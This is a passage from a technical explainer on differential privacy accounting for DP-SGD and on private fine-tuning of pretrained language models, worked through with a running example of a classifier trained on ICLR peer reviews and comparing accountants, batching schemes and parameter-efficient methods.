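When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε, so random sampling reduces the step's ε by a factor of about 33. When ε is large, sampling subtracts only about ln(1/q), which is 3.5 here. The step at σ = 1 is between these cases. Sampling lowers its ε from 4.9 to 1.6, and the sum over all steps is about 530.

Advanced composition is a theorem from 2010 that lets privacy loss grow with the square root of the number of steps. In the form quoted by Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, k repetitions of an (ε, δ)-private step are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private with

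$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The second term is small only if each step has a small ε. In the ICLR run it dominates, and the total is nearly 2,800, which is higher than plain addition gives. With more noise, the theorem improves greatly on plain addition. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 steps with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, for which plain addition gives an ε of more than 200 and advanced composition gives 9.34.

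Both methods give loose bounds because they summarise each step by one (ε, δ) pair, which describes a very unlucky outcome, and then count that outcome at every step.

### The privacy loss of a step

Better accountants look at the whole range of outcomes. Suppose the attacker knows every review except one, and knows the gradient that this review would have. Only the component of the noisy sum along that gradient carries information about the review. Measure it in units of C, after subtracting the contribution of all the known reviews, and call it x. If the review is not in the dataset, x is pure noise with mean 0. If it is, x has mean 1 with probability q and mean 0 otherwise. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of x in the two cases:

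$$L(x)=\ln\!\left(1-q+q\,e^{(2x-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\right).$$

In the ICLR run, x = 0 gives a loss of −0.012, so the attacker becomes very slightly more confident that the review is absent. The loss is 0.29 at x = 3 and 1.3 at x = 5. It reaches 1.6, the amount that basic composition adds for every step, only when x is at least 5.4. The chance of this in any one step is about one in five million, even if the review is in the dataset.

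The loss for the whole run is the sum of the losses of its steps. ε and δ describe the upper tail of this sum, and the remaining methods estimate that tail in different ways.

### The moments accountant and Rényi differential privacy

Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant computes the log moments of the privacy loss L, which are the logarithms of the average of $e^{\lambda L}$ for various λ. These add up from step to step, and Markov's inequality then turns the total into a bound on the tail of L. For the run with 10,000 steps and σ = 4, this gave an ε of 1.26 instead of 9.34.

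Ilya Mironov's Rényi differential privacy (2017) has since absorbed this method. It measures the difference between the output distribution P with a record and the distribution Q without it by the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

A larger α gives more weight to rare outcomes with a high privacy loss. For a step of DP-SGD and a whole-number α, the divergence has a closed form:

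$$\rho(\alpha)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^k\,e^{k(k-1)/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The divergence of the whole run is at most Tρ(α). Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, uses the following formula to convert it into an ordinary ε:

$$\varepsilon=T\rho(\alpha)+\ln\!\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)-\frac{\ln(\delta\alpha)}{\alpha-1}.$$

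The result is valid for every α, so the accountant tries many and keeps the smallest ε. In the ICLR run the best whole number is 5:

| Order α | Divergence of one step | Divergence of 328 steps | Added by the conversion | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0038 | 1.25 | 3.09 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 0.0054 | 1.78 | 2.25 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 0.0082 | 2.70 | 1.76 | 4.46 |

Fractional orders hardly improve on this, so the Rényi accountant gives ε ≈ 4.0. Composition takes the same time for ten steps as for a million. Most of the precision is lost in the conversion, because a single moment cannot exactly determine the tail of a distribution. The true ε is never higher than the reported one.

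### The central-limit formula

The sum of many small independent losses is approximately normal. Gaussian differential privacy, due to Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su, uses this to replace the whole run by a single release of one number with sensitivity μ and noise of standard deviation 1. For DP-SGD with random sampling,

$$\mu=q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)},$$

and the exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism then converts μ into an ε at the chosen δ.

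The ICLR run has μ = 0.0305 × √(328 × 1.718) ≈ 0.72, which gives ε ≈ 3.0 at δ = $10^{-5}$. A spreadsheet is enough for this calculation. Doubling q doubles μ, as does quadrupling the number of steps. When σ is already small, the exponential makes μ rise steeply with any further cut in noise.

The formula is only an approximation, however, and it usually underestimates ε. At σ = 1 a single step can occasionally produce a large privacy loss, so the true sum has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and δ = $10^{-5}$ lies far out in that tail. In a test with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = $10^{-7}$, Gopi and colleagues found that the central-limit accountant can significantly underreport ε, while the Rényi accountant significantly overestimates it. Overestimating ε wastes some accuracy, but underestimating it is more dangerous because the reviewers have less protection than reported.

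### Numerical accountants

The loss of the run is a sum of independent losses, so one can compute its distribution directly. Gopi and colleagues' accountant cuts off the far ends of the loss distribution for one step and rounds the rest to a fine grid. It then uses the fast Fourier transform to compute the distribution of the sum efficiently. The rounding preserves the average loss, so most of the errors cancel over many steps, and the grid can be coarser than in earlier methods. Computing time for T identical steps grows roughly with √T, compared with $T^{1.5}$ for the best previous method. The accountant returns both an upper and a lower bound on ε, which were nearly equal in the paper's test case.

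For the ICLR run, a saddle-point approximation to the same distribution gives an ε of about 3.6, probably accurate to within 0.1. The central-limit formula is therefore about 0.5 too low and the Rényi accountant about 0.5 too high.

| Method | ε for the ICLR run at δ = $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|
| Basic composition, ignoring random sampling | 1,830 |
| Advanced composition with amplification | 2,800 |
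| Basic composition with amplification | 530 |
| Rényi accountant | 4.0 |
| Privacy loss distribution | 3.6 |
| Central-limit formula | 3.0 (too low) |

Numerical accountants of this kind are often called lossless because they keep the whole distribution and lose nothing when converting it to ε and δ, but they don't always give the lowest ε. Bok studied a version of DP-SGD that draws batches of a fixed size, with neighbouring datasets that differ by replacing one record. In this setting, a lossless accountant has to combine two different cases to get one pair of worst-case distributions that covers every possible ε at once, which makes the bound looser with every step. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one order at a time. Bok's Rényi accountant gave a lower ε than the lossless accountants over many steps, and sometimes a higher one over few.

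All these methods assume that the attacker sees the noisy gradient of every step, even though the conference would publish only the finished classifier. Researchers have proved better bounds for releasing just the final parameters, but Bok notes that these need restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss function, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

### How much accuracy a tighter accountant buys

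A tighter accountant allows less noise for the same ε. Behnia, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on text classification in *Privately Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Differential Privacy*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base at ε = 8 on four standard tasks with 67,000 to 393,000 training examples, using different accountants to set the noise. They trained with a variant of DP-SGD that uses smaller, low-rank matrices, and averaged the results of three runs.

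| Task | σ, Rényi | σ, numerical | Accuracy, Rényi | Accuracy, numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference, 3 classes) | 0.650 | 0.607 | 81.25% | 81.22% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 0.829 | 0.768 | 86.63% | 86.79% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.658 | 0.614 | 84.60% | 84.78% |
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 0.921 | 0.849 | 89.24% | 91.82% |

With Gopi and colleagues' numerical accountant, training needed 7 to 8% less noise. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points on three of the tasks despite this reduction, so the 2.6-point gain on SST-2 is hard to attribute to the accountant. In the Opacus tutorial described earlier, a tenfold cut in noise raised accuracy by about eight points, and at that rate a 7% cut would add about a quarter of a point.

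Behnia and colleagues mainly promoted a third accountant, based on the Edgeworth expansion, which refines the central-limit approximation. It reduced the noise by a further 3 to 6% and raised accuracy by another 0.1 to 0.9 points. But when a numerical accountant's upper and lower bounds almost meet, no valid accountant can reduce the noise by that much more, so the Edgeworth runs probably used somewhat more than ε = 8.

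The choice of accountant can also lower accuracy if it comes with a different way of drawing batches. Ahmadi, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Implementing Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, fine-tuned BERT on language tasks with the data spread over several clients. They used fixed-size batches, so that small devices would not run out of memory, and a Rényi accountant designed for such batches. Accuracy was on average 1.33% lower at ε = 10 and 1.9% lower at ε = 6 than with the standard accountant for random sampling.

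A numerical accountant takes only a few seconds to run, so there is little reason not to use one. But the gain is much smaller than the errors that arise when the accountant's assumptions don't match the training run.

### Shuffled batches reported as random sampling

The calculations above assume Poisson sampling, the random batching described earlier. Many programmers shuffle the reviews instead. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), even state-of-the-art implementations often shuffle but report the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

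In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated how wrong the reported ε can be. For a single pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = $10^{-6}$ and σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling. With shuffling, it is above 10.99, almost exactly its value for batches in a fixed, publicly known order. When σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling. These figures assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows all the other records and the gradients are as revealing as possible, but ε is by definition a worst-case measure.

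Shuffling gives weaker privacy than Poisson sampling because shuffled batches depend on one another. Each review appears exactly once per pass, in a batch of known size, so an attacker who knows the other reviews can use the batches that don't contain the target review to help work out which batch does. Poisson sampling draws each batch independently, so the contents of one batch give no information about which reviews are in the next.

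In the ICLR run the difference is about a factor of five. If the conference shuffles the reviews once and keeps that order for all ten epochs, each review takes part exactly ten times. With a public order, the ten releases would be equivalent to one release with noise $1/\sqrt{10}$, which gives ε ≈ 18. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, derived a lower bound for this kind of shuffling, which is also about 18 for the ICLR settings. The conference would report 3.6 for a run whose ε is about 18. Reshuffling before every epoch can't increase the privacy loss and should reduce it, but the paper proves only a lower bound for that case too, so 18 is still the figure the conference could safely report.

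The same paper compared shuffling with Poisson sampling on the task of predicting clicks from 46 million ad records. At equal noise, models trained with the two kinds of batches performed about the same. At small ε, shuffling produced worse models, even though the researchers gave it the most favourable noise level that their lower bound allowed. At very large ε, shuffling needs less noise than Poisson sampling, so the usual practice overstates the privacy loss. Shuffling also produced slightly better models in that range.

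Without noise, Poisson sampling did somewhat worse, possibly because it skips some records by chance. In a run of one epoch, about 37% of records never enter a batch. Over the ten epochs of the ICLR run, the expected number of skipped reviews is less than one.

### Batches that outgrow the hardware

Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size. The batches in the ICLR run average 256 reviews with a standard deviation of about 16. Suppose hardware limits the program to 320 reviews at a time, and it drops any excess. If a batch is already full, adding one review pushes another out, so the sum of the clipped gradients can change by 2C instead of C.

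A batch of more than 320 reviews turns up in about one step in 25,000, or in about 1.3% of complete runs. *Scalable DP-SGD* deals with this by adding an extra term to δ:

$$T\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\Pr[\text{batch too large}].$$

At a limit of 320, this term is about 0.5, which makes the guarantee worthless. It becomes negligible only when the limit reaches about 365, more than 40% above the average batch size, and most of that extra capacity would go unused.

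Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, gives a tighter bound on ε. It treats each step as a mixture of two cases, with sensitivity C if the batch has room and 2C if it is full. The probability of a full batch doesn't depend on any one review's content, so the accountant can average the two privacy loss distributions, weighted by the probability of each case. With a limit of 320, the doubled sensitivity applies so rarely that ε hardly changes. If truncation happens at every step, the result is the same as for fixed-size batches, which need twice the noise. The program must choose the dropped reviews at random for this analysis to apply. Google's open-source accounting library now includes the method.

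Ganesh warns that the version of the guarantee for adding and removing records depends on the exact number of records. That number isn't public under this convention, so the guarantee may not combine correctly with other releases from the same data.

The standard analysis also requires the batch sizes to stay secret. That is easy on a single computer, but in federated training, where many devices send in their gradients, the server can count the messages. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) solves both this problem and that of truncation by adding dummy records with zero gradients to every batch. The number of dummies is drawn from a fixed public distribution, so an observer sees only a noisy count. Removing a real record is equivalent to turning it into a dummy, so the sum changes by at most C even if the batch is full.

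In their tests, with a well-chosen distribution, the dummies raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once their average number reached the standard deviation of the batch size. For the ICLR run, that would mean about 16 dummies per batch. At the same share of real records per batch, the method had a significantly lower privacy loss than Ganesh's analysis gives for truncation alone.

### Which neighbours, and which δ

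Two valid calculations for the same run can give different values of ε if they define neighbouring datasets differently. Accountants for Poisson sampling normally use the add-or-remove convention. Under the replace-one convention, a review may be replaced by one that pulls the sum in the opposite direction. For the ICLR run, the central-limit calculation then gives μ ≈ 1.2 instead of 0.72, and ε rises from 3.0 to about 5.4.

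The difference is larger for batches of fixed size. Replacing a record in such a batch can change the sum by 2C, so the conference would have to raise σ from 1 to 2 to get roughly the same ε as with Poisson sampling under the add-or-remove convention.

Some researchers use a compromise called zero-out adjacency, which replaces a record with a blank one whose gradient is zero. The number of records stays the same, which makes it possible to analyse shuffled batches. For plain Poisson sampling, the guarantee is equivalent to the one for adding or removing a record. All the comparisons above between shuffling and Poisson sampling use zero-out adjacency.

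The choice of δ has a smaller effect. For the ICLR run, the privacy loss distribution gives an ε of about 3.0 at δ = $10^{-4}$, 3.6 at $10^{-5}$ and 4.1 at $10^{-6}$. One paper could therefore report this run as ε = 3 at δ = $10^{-4}$ and another as ε = 4.1 at δ = $10^{-6}$.

### Tuning runs that nobody counts

People usually train a private classifier with several learning rates, batch sizes and clipping norms, then keep the best result. Each attempt uses the private reviews, and the choice of the best one also depends on them. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) notes that researchers often ignore the privacy loss from tuning.

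One can count every trial run as more training. If the conference makes nine trial runs and one final run with the settings of the example, the total is 3,280 steps, and ε rises from 3.6 to about 12. Adding the ε values of the ten runs would give 36, so a good accountant helps here too. But with 100 runs, even careful composition gives an ε of more than 50.

This calculation allows the conference to publish all ten classifiers. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar showed in 2019 that publishing only the best one uses less of the privacy budget, provided that the number of runs is random. The total ε is then a constant multiple of the ε for a single run, for example three times as large. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke refined this result with Rényi accounting in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021). They found that ε may double or triple when the accounting includes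 tuning, so the conference would report an ε between 7 and 11.

For ten runs, that is only a modest improvement on 12, but the advantage grows with the number of runs. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), if one draws the number of runs from a truncated negative binomial distribution, the privacy loss increases very slowly as that number grows. However, the conference then can't decide in advance exactly how many settings to try, and the guarantee holds only for this tuning procedure. It no longer applies if someone looks at the first few results and then thinks of a better setting to try.

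The guide also describes an older approach from Abadi and colleagues. It draws several settings from a larger list, trains a private model with each, and picks one using the exponential mechanism, which chooses at random but favours better models. A longer list lowers the privacy loss and permits more trials, but it makes the choice less reliable, so the published model may not be the best one.

If a conference tunes without noise and trains privately only once, at the end, the tuning trials still use the private reviews, so their influence on the final settings has to count as well. Those settings may also not suit private training. Papernot and Steinke point to earlier work in which the best activation function, the nonlinear operation between a network's layers, differed between private and non-private training. A conference could avoid both problems by tuning on public text that resembles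 the private reviews, which adds nothing to ε.

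## Pretrained models and the choice of parameters to train

Starting from a model pretrained on a large body of public text helps far more than tighter accounting, which saves a few percent of the noise. The pretrained weights don't depend on the private documents, so using them uses up none of the privacy budget. Because the model has already learned the language, private training only has to teach it the labels.

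*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares private image classifiers on ImageNet. Private training from scratch reached an accuracy of 39.2% at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

### The first private fine-tuning results

Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020), in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, pretrained a small neural network on the Brown corpus, a general collection of English texts, and then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on 10,000 Reddit comments, which stood in for private data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

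Private training on the Reddit comments alone produced useless models. Private fine-tuning of the pretrained network at ε = 9.75 reduced perplexity from 1,585 to 1,473, about a fifth of the reduction from non-private fine-tuning, which reached 1,038. All these models were poor by the standards of the time (GPT-2 scored 45 after non-private fine-tuning), and a larger version of the network failed completely at the same noise level.

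In 2021 two groups independently got much closer to non-private accuracy by starting from better pretrained models. One was Li and colleagues, whose advice on batch sizes and learning rates is described above. The other was Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022), who trained only a small set of added parameters in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They used four classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language benchmarks. At ε = 6.7, their private RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, reached 87.8% accuracy on the inference task MNLI, compared with 90.2% without privacy.

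Yu and colleagues then repeated their experiments with the settings Li and colleagues recommended, and their results improved by about a point. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-Large in percent at ε = 6.7. The private figures for training all weights are from Li and colleagues. Adapters and LoRA are two ways of training a small number of extra parameters.

| Method | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | Average |
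|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no privacy | 90.2 | 96.4 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 93.4 |
| All weights, private | 86.4 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Adapters, private | 88.6 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| LoRA, private | 89.0 | 95.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 91.3 |

The best earlier private result on these four tasks was an average accuracy of 83.9% at ε = 8, with a smaller model. Some of the apparent improvement in ε comes from accounting. Yu and colleagues used the same noise multipliers as that earlier work, for which a numerical accountant gives ε = 6.7 instead of the reported 8. They also picked the best of four learning rates and several adapter sizes, but the ε they report seems to cover only a single run.

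Tightening the privacy budget reduced accuracy surprisingly little. With LoRA and the original settings, going from ε = 6.7 to ε = 1 lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on MNLI and by 2.2 to 2.8 points on the other three tasks. These figures set δ to one over the number of records, which is rather lenient. With a δ ten times smaller, the ε = 1 runs have an ε of about 1.4. The datasets are also large, with 67,000 to 392,000 training examples, so the figures don't carry over to a dataset of a few thousand reviews.

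### Why larger models lose less

In their original experiments on MNLI, Yu and colleagues found that private training lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy by 4.1 points (from 87.6% to 83.5%) but RoBERTa-Large's by only 2.4. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to generate text. This surprised them because the noise vector added in training has a larger norm for larger models, and in earlier work smaller private models had often done better.

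A rough calculation shows why the number of parameters can matter so little. Suppose the noise shifts every parameter by an independent random amount with standard deviation $s$. The noise is as likely to push the model in a good direction as in the opposite one, so to first order the effects cancel. What remains is the effect of curvature, that is, how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its current position in either direction. The average increase in the error is about

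$$\tfrac12 s^2\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the curvature along the $j$-th of $d$ perpendicular directions. If all directions were equally curved, the damage would grow in proportion to $d$. If only 200 of them are strongly curved, it makes little difference whether the model has one million parameters or a billion.

Pretrained models seem to be closer to the second case, and Yu and colleagues cite evidence that the number of directions that matter for fine-tuning falls as models get larger. They suggest this as a possible explanation for their results but did not test it with private training. Researchers have also proved that the error of DP-SGD need not grow with the number of parameters, but only for convex loss functions, not for neural networks as a whole.

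Larger models probably also benefit from a better starting point. If the pretrained model already represents the difference between praise and criticism, a few noisy training steps are enough to connect that difference to the labels.

### Which parameters to train

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, or a researcher can freeze most of them and train only a few. The main options for a classifier are:

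- **All weights.** Every parameter can adapt, and every parameter receives noise.
- **Adapters.** These are small extra layers placed between the frozen ones. A variant called Compacter builds them from even fewer numbers.
- **LoRA (low-rank adaptation).** Each large weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training learns a correction $LR$, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a width (or rank) of 16, the correction has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.
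- **Bias terms.** These are the constants that each layer adds to its output.
- **Prompts.** Training learns a few artificial word vectors that go in front of every document, and leaves the model itself alone.
- **The final layer.** Training fits only the linear layer at the top of the network.

For the ICLR example, with RoBERTa-base, σ = 1 and batches of 256 reviews, the formula $\sigma C\sqrt d/B$ gives the following noise lengths. The rows above the final-layer row omit the final layer's parameters, which add little. The last row is for a classifier that uses only eight features of each review.

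| What training changes | Parameters | Length of the noise per step |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 125 million | 44C |
| Adapters | 1.75 million | 5.2C |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.2 million | 4.2C |
| Bias terms | 102,000 | 1.2C |
| Compacter | 69,000 | 1.0C |
| Prompt of 20 vectors | 15,360 | 0.5C |
| Final layer | 3,845 | 0.24C |
| Linear layer on eight features | 45 | 0.03C |

The length of the noise is a poor guide to accuracy. LoRA's noise is a tenth as long as the noise for all weights, but with good settings its advantage on RoBERTa-base was only about three points (an average of 88.2% against 85.0% at ε = 6.7). Compacter has much less noise than LoRA, yet it did slightly worse in the original experiments (86.2% against 87.2%). The curvature argument helps explain this, because removing noise from directions that hardly affect the error improves accuracy little, while freezing a useful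 direction reduces it somewhat. Yu and colleagues did not test bias terms or prompts, so their results don't show whether these smaller sets of parameters would lose more accuracy.

Unsuitable settings can also exaggerate the benefit of training fewer parameters. In the first version of their experiment, Yu and colleagues averaged only 68.5% accuracy when they trained all of RoBERTa-base's weights privately, almost 19 points below LoRA. They later attributed this to batches that were too small and to half-precision arithmetic, which can round very small numbers to zero. The same settings affected LoRA and adapters much less.

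There is still a good reason to prefer LoRA or adapters on small datasets. Yu and colleagues argue that noise on all the weights can make the model lose what it learned in pretraining, especially when there is little private data, whereas frozen weights can't be damaged. Their RoBERTa-base results fit this. LoRA beat training all the weights by 6.8 points on SST-2 (67,000 examples) and 3.5 points on QNLI (104,000), but by only about one point on QQP and MNLI (over 360,000 each). This is only suggestive, because the four tasks also differ in other ways.

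Private LoRA also uses less memory and time than private training of all weights. For RoBERTa-Large, training all weights took 27.9 gigabytes and 715 seconds per pass through SST-2, while LoRA took 6.1 gigabytes and 271 seconds. A conference could publish just the small LoRA matrices, which anyone could combine with the public model.

LoRA has a weakness of its own under DP-SGD. The algorithm adds noise to the two small matrices separately, but the model uses their product:

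$$(L+N_L)(R+N_R)=LR+L N_R+N_L R+N_L N_R .$$

In the product $LR$, the size of each matrix scales the noise added to the other. Many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, multiplying $L$ by 10 and dividing $R$ by 10 leaves the model unchanged but makes the noise term $LN_R$ ten times larger. Wang and Zhang show in *PRISM* (ICML 2026) that this can amplify the noise uncontrollably. Their method adds noise that depends only on the product, so the choice of pair doesn't matter.

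### Training the head first

Fine-tuning all the weights has a further problem, which comes from the final layer, also called the head. The encoder (the rest of the network) is pretrained, but the head usually starts with random numbers. If $h$ is the encoder's output for a review and $W$ is the head's matrix, the gradient that reaches the encoder is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial h}=W^\top(p-y),$$

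where $p$ is the list of predicted class probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. While $W$ is random, this gradient tells the encoder to change its features in directions that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers have shown, with proofs for two-layer networks and experiments on real datasets, that full private fine-tuning can distort the pretrained features in this way. Non-private training can have the same problem, but the noise probably makes it worse, because the head takes longer to become useful.

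The remedy is to train only the head at first and then all the weights. Both phases use the private reviews, so they share one budget. The privacy accounting doesn't depend on how many parameters a step changes, so a conference could train the head for the first 100 of its 328 steps and the whole network for the other 228, and still report ε = 3.6. The head needs enough steps to correct the misalignment, but too many leave little budget for the encoder. If the budget is very tight, it may be best to train only the head.

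Li and colleagues avoid the randomly initialized head by turning classification into a fill-in-the-blank task. The model predicts a missing word that stands for the label, so it classifies with its pretrained word-prediction head.

### A linear classifier on frozen embeddings

If training changes only the head, the encoder has to process each review just once. It turns the review into an embedding, and private training fits a linear classifier to the embeddings. This takes little compute. The loss function is also convex, so the tighter privacy bounds for releasing only the final parameters can apply.

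Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, tested such a classifier on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They embedded 20,000 reviews with a frozen sentence encoder and reduced each embedding from 768 numbers to eight, so the linear classifier needed only nine parameters. At ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, it did as well as the non-private version.

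Their method adds noise once, at the end of training, instead of at every step. The difficulty is to know how much noise is enough. Ghitu and Wicker run ordinary training with clipped gradients and, alongside it, compute for each parameter an interval that is certain to contain its final value even if up to $k$ reviews were different. From these intervals they get an upper bound $A^k$ on how much a single further change could move the parameters. The noise is then proportional to

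$$\max_k\; e^{-\beta k}A^k,$$

with a small constant β that depends on ε. It would not be safe to use only the bound for the actual dataset ($k=0$), because the amount of noise would then itself reveal something about the reviews. Taking the maximum over all $k$ makes the noise level change only gradually from one dataset to its neighbours.

DP-SGD with the same settings and tight accounting also matched non-private accuracy on IMDB at ε = 1, so the good result is probably due more to the tiny classifier than to the certified intervals. The new method has a clearer advantage under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), although it then needed ε = 5 to match the non-private classifier. It also takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and its noise grows with the number of parameters, so it suits only small models.

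Freezing the encoder limits what the classifier can learn. In Ghitu and Wicker's comparison on SST-2, fine-tuning the encoder with private LoRA gave the best results in most settings. A hybrid that uses part of the privacy budget for LoRA and the rest for a certified head came within four points of the non-private accuracy of 94.3%. With only 10,000 training sentences, the hybrid outperformed either method alone. For ICLR reviews, a conference would also have to find the eight features in public text or use part of the privacy budget to find them.

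### Confining the noise to a subspace

LoRA and adapters fix in advance which parameters can change. Another approach is to look for the few directions in which fine-tuning moves the model, project each gradient onto them, and add noise only to the projected gradient. All the parameters can still change, but only along those directions.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, fine-tune a model in two stages with DP-SFT. They first train all the weights for one epoch and record snapshots of the model. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a table of numbers, then extracts the 32 or 64 directions that best describe how the weights moved. In the second stage, DP-SGD projects the gradients onto these directions, clips them, adds noise to the resulting 32 or 64 numbers, and maps the result back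 to the full set of weights.

The reported accuracy is high, but it depends heavily on where the directions come from. The table shows results in percent for RoBERTa-base at ε = 4.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no privacy | 95.1 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| DP-SFT, main result | 93.2 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| DP-SFT, directions from another film-review dataset | 90.1 | 90.9 | not tested | not tested |
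| DP-SFT, directions found privately with ε = 3 | 78.9 | 86.0 | 65.7 | 35.8 |
| Adapters, private | 89.1 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 75.7 |
| LoRA, private | 88.8 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 43.3 |
| All weights, private | 75.9 | 78.9 | 60.0 | 33.5 |

The main result is better than both versions whose privacy is clear, so it probably uses directions that Zheng and colleagues computed from the private dataset without noise. If so, the true privacy loss is higher than the stated ε. The main results also hardly changed when the privacy budget fell from ε = 4 to ε = 1, as one would expect if much of the information reached the model before any noise was added.

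The comparison methods, all trained with batches of only 32 examples, also did unusually badly. Private LoRA scored 43.3% on MNLI here, but Yu and colleagues got 83.5% with the same model at ε = 6.7 and batches of 2,000. The difference in ε can't explain the 40-point gap.

The version with borrowed directions is the most useful. It reached 90.1% accuracy on SST-2 and 90.9% on IMDB, one to two points above the comparison methods in the table. But both datasets consist of film reviews with the same two labels, and directions from film reviews would probably suit peer reviews less well.

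Public data isn't the only possible source of directions. *PE-SGD* (ICLR 2026) uses artificial documents that the model itself writes. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradients of about 200 such documents and finds the mixture of them that best approximates the private gradient. With the artificial gradients as the columns of $G$ and the average private gradient as $h$, the weights of the mixture are

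$$z=(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top h .$$

Only these 200 weights need noise, however large the model is. The documents with the largest noisy weights then serve as examples for generating the next batch of artificial documents, so the directions adapt as the network changes.

The method targets very small datasets, and its tests measure next-word prediction, not classification. According to the summary site Papernotes, the tests used 400 private documents and a language model with three billion parameters. At ε = 1, the method reached a loss of 2.20 (perplexity 9.0) on medical abstracts, compared with 2.37 (perplexity 10.7) for DP-SGD. Its lead over DP-SGD narrows with more private data.

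The zeroth-order methods described earlier add noise to the fewest values, only one number per step. *Private Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Tang et al., 2025) reports results comparable to DP-SGD with such a method, and better results under pure differential privacy.

One can also add noise to the full gradient as usual and remove some of it afterwards. In *Sample-Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning via Gradient Matrix Denoising*, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025) observe that the gradient of a weight matrix normally has low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of it. Noise destroys this structure. Random matrix theory predicts what a matrix of pure noise looks like, so their algorithm can separate the real patterns from the noise and restore the low rank. This step is post-processing, so it doesn't affect ε. They applied the algorithm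 to RoBERTa on GLUE tasks to make training more efficient.

### Choosing the public text

Pretraining helps most when the public text resembles the private documents. Comparing several public sources by training and testing on the private data would use some of the privacy budget in every trial. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compare them that uses less of the budget.

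They train a small stand-in model on each public source. Then they look for the weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$, one per source, for which the weighted average of the stand-ins' predictions best fits the private data:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\text{average error of}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i f_i(x).$$

This is a convex problem with only $k$ unknowns, so DP-SGD can solve it with little noise. The weights determine how much of each source is used to pretrain the real model. Chen and colleagues use one part of the private data to find the weights and the rest for private fine-tuning, which leaves less data for each step. Because each document enters only one of the two computations, the total ε is the larger of the two values, not their sum.

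They tested the method on chest X-rays and next-word prediction, but not on text classification. On the Enron emails, with a privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's messages together, choosing the mixture of public-domain texts lowered perplexity by up to 16%. On X-rays, the average gain in AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones) was about 0.03. A peer-review classifier might benefit similarly from a mixture of scientific papers, product reviews and forum discussions. With only 8,396 reviews, however, setting some aside to choose the mixture is a greater loss of training data.

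### Is public text really public?

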